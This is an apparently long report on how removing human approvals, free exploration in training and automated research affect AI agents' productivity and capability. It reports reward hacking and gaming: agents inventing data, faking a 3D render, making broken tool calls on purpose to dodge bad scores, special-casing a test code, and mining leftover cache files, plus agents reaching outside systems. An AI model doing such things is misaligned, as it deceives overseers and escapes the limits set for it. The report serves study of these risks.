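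Removing approval requests saves much more time when nobody is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review and merging. A single request for approval at 10:15 could have stopped the work until morning.

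A person can also run several agents at once. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one operator can manage the *fan-out*. Each robot needs some attention, then runs unattended for a while, and the operator uses that time to attend to the others:

agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1

If each agent runs unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can manage 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents. If the runs last 40 minutes, she can manage 21. She is busy for the whole hour in both cases, but with the longer runs each agent gets about 3 minutes of her attention per hour instead of 10.

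Twenty-one is an upper limit because it assumes the agents never need her at the same time and she can switch between them instantly. If she needs 3 extra minutes each time to recall what an agent was doing, the number falls to 9. The formula also assumes that longer runs need no more of her attention. A 40-minute run may produce four times as much code as a 10-minute run. If she reads all of it, she needs 8 minutes per cycle and can again manage only 6 agents. Longer runs therefore let her manage more agents only if she reads a smaller share of their work or has a quicker way to check it, such as automatic tests.

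Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If attention time stayed fixed, that increase would let an operator go from running 6 agents to 46. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four. He is one person in a vendor's article, but his case is consistent with approvals being only one limit on how many agents a person can use.

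### How errors accumulate

Suppose a repair takes *n* steps, such as editing a file or running a command. If each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result, the repair succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. A 100-step repair would then succeed about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

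The formula leaves out self-correction. If failing tests let the agent find and fix 80% of its errors, its 99% success rate per step effectively rises to 99.8%, and the 100-step run succeeds about 82% of the time.

A person can also check the work partway through and send the agent back. Suppose a check takes as long as 10 steps, including the wait, and always finds any error, after which the agent starts again from the last check. With *m* steps between checks and an error rate of *e* per step, the expected length of a 100-step job is

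(100/m) × (m + 10) / (1 − e)^m

| Steps between checks | Expected length at 1% errors per step | Expected length at 0.1% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 202 |
| 25 | 180 | 144 |
| 50 | 198 | 126 |
| 100 | 301 | 122 |

For the agent that errs once in 100 steps, checking every 25 steps takes 40% less time than checking only at the end. For the agent that errs once in 1,000 steps, a single check at the end is the quickest of the four. If a check takes as long as *c* steps, the best number of steps between checks, *m*, roughly satisfies m(m + c) = c/e. This gives about 27 steps for the first agent and 95 for the second. Quicker checks should come more often. If an automatic test takes only as long as one step, the first agent should run it every nine or ten steps.

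These results depend on the reviewer noticing the error. Halfway through the 100 steps, the less reliable agent has a 40% chance of having made a mistake. If it has, a perfect check saves the remaining 50 steps, so checking saves about 20 steps on average, enough to justify a delay of 10. A reviewer who notices one error in seven saves only about 3 steps on average, so the owner would do better to let the agent finish. She could also have five agents attempt the whole job independently. If each has a 37% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time, although someone still has to find out which one.

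Real work doesn't follow the formula closely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from freelance projects in design, architecture, video and other fields. Models' success rates did not fall on projects that took human professionals longer. The models took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Errors may still accumulate with each step an agent takes, since human hours are a poor measure of the number of steps. But outside software, how long a job takes a person seems to be a bad guide to how long an agent can work unchecked.

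### Output after developers adopted agents

In the most direct figure on removing approvals, Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic gives no study design, and the users chose the mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive or had code that was easier to test. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, 25% is much smaller than the ninefold increase in the time between interruptions, though the ninefold figure covers all Claude Code use.

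He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, but it covers AI adoption as a whole. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

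Not all of that increase came from AI. Developers had started using the tools in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates for the average effect of adoption, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase.

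The developers do not seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adoption raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but the 12% increase in older projects was not statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

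Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, group AI coding tools by how closely a developer supervises them. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent writes code while the developer watches and approves changes. An unsupervised agent works alone on an assigned task and returns a pull request. The study uses data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and matches adopters of each tool with similarly active developers from one year earlier. The table shows the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to a developer's earlier output. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a release is a version published for people to use.

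| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30%. The release figure includes nothing from unsupervised agents, which could not publish releases themselves, so the study cannot show whether the agents' extra code led to more finished software.

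Developers who adopt a new tool may be entering a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if busy periods explained the entire 23% rise, most of the effect of supervised agents would remain.

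### Where the work piles up

Demirer and colleagues explain the small increase in releases by the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* while human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

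θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. Their results fit a σ of 0.25, or a ρ of −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. In that case, more autonomy in writing code adds very little output unless review and release also speed up.

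The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after a first human review than comparable ones from the same authors. The company coped mainly by having AI review code as well. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Letting agents write more of the code created pressure to remove human checks from review too.

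Code quality did not obviously decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, these measures miss defects that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Maintainers of open-source projects often seem to skip reviewing pull requests made with AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests made by people with AI closed faster than other kinds, and that 79% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but their author. *Comprehension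 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

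Customers can also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number has risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Five agents that each build a new feature every day help the web-shop owner only if she can decide which features to keep and customers want those features.

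### Agents alone and agents with people

Human involvement does not always improve an AI system's work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. Most of these experiments involved single decisions and older systems, so they offer limited guidance on agents that work for hours.

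Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 longer tasks, including analysing data, designing a logo and building a web page. They recorded 48 sessions by hired professionals and 64 by agents. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to make a result look complete. The professionals could use AI tools. Those who used AI for steps within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who handed the process over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. The groups were small, the professionals chose how to use AI, and the models are now old. But the slowdown shows that handing work to a faster agent can still delay the person responsible for the result.

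The freelance projects mentioned above come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents working alone. The index has 240 projects, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

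Better models account for only part of the increase, because the test conditions improved too. In the newer runs, a second agent criticised each draft and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this process improved the results. It also tried using an AI judge for the final verdict, but the judge could not reliably tell when a project was finished. The AI judge would have passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to have modelled in 3D.

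A low success rate can cancel the savings from cheap labour. Suppose a client tries an agent on a $200 project and hires a professional if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, this saves money on average only if running the agent and checking its work together cost less than about $32. The budget limit for Fable 5 in the test was $150 per project.

The index did not test people and agents working together, so it can't show how much a few human corrections would have helped. It also leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, where asking a question is most useful. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that agents could do a whole job. Newer models do much better on some other professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists pass rates of 45.9% for Google's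 Gemini 4 Carbon and 42.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 122 tasks. These rates can't be compared with the index because the tasks are different and were chosen to have verifiable outcomes.

### How much of the gain comes from autonomy

None of the studies of working developers described here compared the same model on the same tasks under different permissions. Anthropic's comparison comes closest, since both groups used the same product and differed in how they approved actions, but users chose their own group. If its 25% figure is roughly right, it is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle, because people whose work least needs approvals are the most likely to turn them off.

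The GitHub data give another rough indication. Most of the increase in commits came from tools that a person was still watching. Unsupervised agents account for about a fifth of the increase in commits, a quarter of the increase in projects worked on and nearly half of the increase in pull requests. Their share is largest for pull requests partly because they open these themselves. But supervised and unsupervised agents also differ in other ways, including the tasks developers give them.

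Better models probably explain more of the recent growth. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect of adoption on their commits fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete did not change during the period studied. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the rise came mainly from better models rather than from practice.

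He and colleagues could not confirm this at their company. They tested for jumps in output at each model release, but a month with no release showed an effect as large as the real releases did. In their data, output rose with a developer's prior AI use, which could mean that practice matters, but productive developers also accumulate use faster.

The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because each makes the other more valuable. In the example of the 100-step job, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthened the best interval between checks from 27 steps to 95. If the user kept checking every 10 steps, the lower error rate would reduce the expected length of the job only from 221 to 202. If she also switched to a single check at the end, it would fall to 122. With the weaker agent, that switch would raise the expected length from 221 to 301. Most of the gain in this case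 requires both a better model and fewer checks, so no fixed share of it can be credited to either.

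## How acting freely in training makes systems more capable

Autonomy also helps make models more capable. Developers train coding agents by letting them attempt thousands of tasks with nobody approving each step, then adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. This method, called reinforcement learning, can teach a model things that human examples don't contain.

A model that only imitates people learns what a person would probably have done next, but not whether something else would have worked better. As the computer scientist Satinder Singh told Quanta Magazine (2017), the best you can do by learning to imitate humans is to imitate humans. An agent that acts and sees the result can learn what works even if nobody knew it beforehand. If the web-shop agent gets a failing test to pass by rounding a discount before adding tax instead of afterwards, it has found a fix that may not appear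 in any example. It also sees the consequences of mistakes peculiar to it, which examples by skilled programmers seldom show.

### One cycle of training

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to repair the code of online shops. The *task* is a copy of a shop's code with a broken discount function, an instruction to fix it and a set of tests. In an *attempt*, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it decides it has finished. The agent makes eight attempts, each on a fresh copy of the code. Each attempt's *score* is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

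The *adjustment* depends on how each attempt did compared with the others. In a widely used method called GRPO, each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely, without anyone having to identify which edit fixed the discount. The cycle repeats with a new task.

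If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPROUT* that the model then learns nothing from the task, even if most of its steps were correct. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight about 17% of the time, and an agent with a 1% chance fails all eight 92% of the time. An agent therefore learns little from free exploration unless it sometimes succeeds.

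### From Go to self-set tasks

The best-known early success was in the board game Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search then looked ahead and usually found better moves than the network suggested. Training moved the network's estimates towards the search's choices and the actual winner, so the next search started from better estimates.

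After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered much of what human players knew and found strategies they had not used. AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and a simpler search, so the match alone can't show how much dropping the human games helped. Silver and colleagues also compared the self-taught player more directly with one trained on human games, and the self-taught player was ahead within 24 hours of training.

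Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want general-purpose agents to learn in a similar way. They argue that useful human data is running out, and that human judges limit a system because they may not recognise a strategy better than their own. They would rather reward an agent for measured consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's larger forecast, that such learning will produce superhuman agents in many fields, is an argument and not an experimental result.

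AlphaProof still began with human proofs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human-written tasks from reinforcement learning altogether. Their model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then gets a puzzle with the program, the input or the output missing. If *s* is the share of its attempts that solve the puzzle, the reward for having proposed it is

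1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for setting a task that it solves one time in four, and nothing for setting a trivial or impossible one. After this training, a small coding model's average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, however, improved less with self-set tasks (from 16.0 to 19.2) than with human-selected ones (to 20.5).

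Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) moved from puzzles to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They trained one model to both plant bugs in a codebase and repair them. The model plants a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier improvement, then weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. A repair must make the original tests pass again. The method needs neither human descriptions of bugs nor instructions for running the tests. The model's scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of real programming problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same base model trained on human bug descriptions and tests.

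### Agents that work for hours

On longer tasks, fewer attempts succeed and each failure wastes more work. Liu and colleagues address this by saving the agent's whole disk and conversation history after every turn. When its attempts fail, the same model reads the test results, chooses an earlier point and tries a different step from there, so it doesn't have to repeat hours of correct preparation. They trained Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared the method with ordinary GRPO, which starts each attempt from the beginning.

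| Set of long coding tasks | Before training | After ordinary GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the model better on one set and worse on the other two, so the average hardly changed. SPROUT raised the average by about 13 points, and each training step took 39.5% less time than with GRPO. This comparison shows that long, free attempts are not enough by themselves. SPROUT provides both saved starting points and more detailed feedback than pass or fail, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

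Other work from 2026 suggests the same. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that a final score doesn't separate useful steps from wasted ones, so they also give the agent credit for opening relevant files and for progress on the tests. They report substantial improvements on two kinds of long software task. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to solve tasks early in training and lose the ability later. *QwenGyre* (2026) extends training to projects that take several hours, where a few slow attempts can leave expensive processors idle.

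### Which freedom produces the gains?

Letting an AI system explore freely in a closed training environment does not require letting it act freely in the world. In training, the shop agent can delete the order database because it is a copy and another is ready, but the same command on the live site loses real orders. A developer can let an agent explore freely in training and then release it in a product that asks the owner before running each command.

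Most of the documented gains came from exploration in closed environments. AlphaGo Zero had a simulated board, Zhao and colleagues' model had a Python interpreter, and the coding agents had isolated copies of software. Even Silver and Sutton, who want agents to act in the real world, take their strongest examples from games and formal mathematics. SPROUT needs a closed environment because it must be able to restore everything the agent has changed, so Liu and colleagues forbid programs that keep running in the background. In the real world, a shop owner can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

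The argument for learning from real use is that simulations leave things out. Silver and Sutton observe that earlier systems mastered simulated tasks but did not progress to open-ended problems. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part to simulate for coding agents. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, collects users' reactions to the current version of its Composer model, adjusts the model, checks it on a set of tests and can release a new version about every five hours.

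In a live comparison, this training made the agent's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they came on top of earlier training and can't be compared directly with benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues still describe simulated environments as the main way to train such models.

Deployment data is also weak evidence for removing human checks, because much of the data's value comes from those checks. Composer learns from whether people keep its edits, undo them or complain. If users stopped reading the edits, more bad ones would stay in the code and the training would reward them. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work for longer to get less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a complete result. That seems right for users who examine the result, but less so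 for those who accept it because it looks finished.

### Scores that can be gamed

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the developer intended. Suppose the shop's test uses only the discount code SPRING10. One of the eight attempts repairs the discount function, and three add a line that accepts only SPRING10. All four pass and get the same advantage, so training reinforces the cheat three times as often as the repair. Giving the agent more freedom to explore makes it more likely to find both the repair and the cheat.

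Cursor met two such problems while training Composer on real use. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the scoring in both cases. Frequent questions may therefore not show that an agent is cautious, because it may ask them for reasons unrelated to how much the user's answer would help.

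Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users notice when an agent hasn't done what they need. But users who notice a missing feature may still miss a security flaw for months. Better tests help in closed environments. In *Arctic-SWE*, strengthening weak tests improved learning even though it made the agent appear to have mastered fewer tasks.

Many kinds of work have no good automatic test. Wei and colleagues gave their model tests to satisfy instead of written bug reports, partly because a program can't easily judge the quality of free text. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs whose output varies from run to run. A reply to an angry customer is even harder to score. Another model could judge it, but the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was far too lenient. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could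 learn to produce work that only looks finished.

Silver and Sutton suggest combining measured results with feedback from users, and changing the reward when people object to what the agent does. They admit that this doesn't guarantee alignment. It also works only if people notice a bad reward and survive its effects, so it suits an agent that offers trial discounts much better than one that chooses medical treatments. Medical results also arrive slowly, and Silver and Sutton think such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself. The limit is weaker where agents can run experiments on a computer, as in much AI research.

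### Environments that are less closed than intended

An environment can contain the answer to a task without its designers realising. Wei and colleagues delete the project's change history before the agent starts, because it might reveal the original code. They also restore the original test files before scoring, in case the agent has altered them.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version. In some of them, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program. The website Random Chaos reports that the model recovered details of the deleted code from leftover Python cache files and by decompiling Java programs. This took real skill, though not the kind the tasks were meant to teach.

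Those answers were still inside the training environment. If an agent gets out, it can act in the outside world with a freedom nobody chose to give it, so the argument for letting agents explore freely depends on how well they are contained. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after agents had reached outside systems.

### What human guidance adds

One objection is that people speed up learning by supplying goals, examples and corrections, so removing this help would slow progress. The evidence supports much of this. Even the methods that use the least human data rely on people to decide what counts as success. When Wei and colleagues asked their model to plant bugs without further guidance, it made trivial one-line changes that taught it little. It learned more when they told it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. They also argue that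 a model can't learn the knowledge people have put into real software from a Python interpreter alone.

Human examples matter as well. The name "Absolute Zero" refers only to the reinforcement-learning stage, and the models in that study had already learned from large amounts of existing text and code. Larger coding models gained more from self-set tasks, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across the three sizes tested. Exploration thus seems to build on earlier knowledge more than it replaces it. But adding examples indiscriminately can be wasteful. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that an agent became more reliable by learning from all the short example runs and then half of the long ones than by learning from all the long ones.

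Corrections can come from a program or from the model itself. In SPROUT, the model reads the failed tests and writes a better next step, then learns to take that step without seeing the test results. According to Random Chaos, Cursor used a related method for Composer 2.5, inserting a hint where the model had gone wrong and training it to act without the hint as it would have with it.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against removing people from training altogether, but a weak one against letting agents act without approval inside a closed environment. For tasks that a test can score, people probably improve capability more by building tasks, tests and barriers than by approving each step, because one good test can score millions of attempts while each approval checks a single action.

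## How far automated research speeds up AI development

People devised the training methods described above, but AI agents now do part of this kind of research. If agents help build a better model, agents running on that model may do better research, which would speed up AI development further. In the extreme case, which AI companies call *recursive self-improvement*, a model builds its successor without human help. How much agents speed up development before that point depends largely on how long the remaining human steps take.

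### The research loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, a researcher whose coding agent loses track of its instructions during long jobs might suspect that it would do better if it wrote itself a summary every hour. She would write the code and collect test tasks, run the experiment while watching for crashes, and work out whether any improvement was real. If the summaries helped, her laboratory would train its next model to write them, and that model would help with the next experiment.

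Agents contribute least to deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers increasingly used agents in every category of work between January and August 2026, notably for technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

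Choosing which ideas to test may even become harder as agents produce more of them. If agents propose fifty promising changes in a week and the laboratory has enough processors to test only five at full size, someone has to pick the five. Writing code faster doesn't recover the computing power that a bad choice wastes. AI can help with part of this. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. But choosing between two existing ideas is easier than deciding which questions are worth researching.

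### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much the remaining human steps matter. Let *a* be the share of the original working time that went into steps an AI system can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster those steps become. A project that used to take one year then takes 1 − *a* years for the unchanged steps and *a*/*s* years for the others, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

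Under Amdahl's law, the steps that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

| Share of original time affected (*a*) | Those steps 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
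| 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |

Making agents faster adds little once they are already fast, but having them take over another step from humans can add a lot. If agents work 50 times as fast as humans, raising the share of the work they do from 80% to 95% roughly triples the overall speed-up.

The published shares of work done by AI are not shares of time, so they can't be used directly as *a*. If Claude writes 80% of the code but coding used to take half of a researcher's time, *a* is about 0.4. Even if that part becomes 50 times faster, research overall becomes only about 1.6 times faster. Current time sheets don't give *a* either, because they record time after AI has sped up the work. If coding once took 80% of a laboratory's time and became 50 times faster, it would now take only about 7%.

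### What the laboratories report

Anthropic measures automation on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

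Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that these ratings come from internal work records, including Slack messages. They describe who did the work, not how long it took. If the 26% were a share of time and that work needed no human effort, the formula would give a speed-up of at most 1.35. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise that work, or higher, because Claude presumably speeds up some of the work it doesn't lead. If Claude doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the overall speed-up would be 1.8.

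OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Running time counts toward the total whether or not it produces a useful result.

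According to OpenAI's figures, agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If a six-hour job still takes a researcher one hour of guidance and checking, the agent makes the researcher at most six times faster on that job, however quickly it writes code.

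The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that the number rose as use of its coding agent grew, but that the company also had much more computing power. Both companies chose what to measure and published their own results. OpenAI also defines "researcher" more broadly than usual, counting everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

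### From more code to more research

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates how much more research this represents, in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. He treats research as a product of code and of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. In his simplest model, the gain in a researcher's output is

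researcher speed-up = M^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives a speed-up of 2.83.

That is more than the bottleneck formula allows, since speeding up half the work can at most double overall speed. The formula assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If so, the amount of code could not have more than doubled either. An eightfold increase therefore means either that researchers have changed how they work, perhaps by running experiments where they once would have argued about the likely result, or that much of the new code is worth little.

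Kwa also varies how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers should now spend less of their time coding and far more on everything else, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If code replaces other work well, they should spend most of their time coding, so it only needs to have become about 5 times faster. The two cases give almost the same answer, 2.75 and 2.91.

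The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to about 2. People also have agents write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa mentions a tool at METR that draws diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another. His central estimate is 2.5, which seems reasonable for researchers whose work is half coding, but he got the figure of one half by asking people what sounded plausible.

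More productive researchers don't speed up AI development by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research and development = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, a labour speed-up of 2.83 makes development 1.77 times faster, and doubling the pace of development would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5. These results assume an exponent of 0.55, which nobody has measured well. If it were 0.4, the same labour speed-up would make development only 1.5 times faster.

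### Can agents do research alone?

Coding agents can already reproduce much existing research. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench, which supplies the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Original research is harder to test, because no program can grade the answers.

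In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent per question. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

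They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and the repair of faulty processor environments, with human help only on logistical problems such as a bug in the surrounding software. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents failed on judgment. They proposed hypotheses much like the human authors' but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

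More supervision by AI didn't solve the problem. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when what they needed was a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This suggests that more computing power would not easily supply the missing steps, at least for the models tested.

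The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might do better, although a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures. The most important uncertainty is how much progress at AI companies requires such open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving a known score, agents could speed up development a great deal without being able to write a good paper. Agents have already beaten human results on some tasks of that kind, such as training a small language model quickly.

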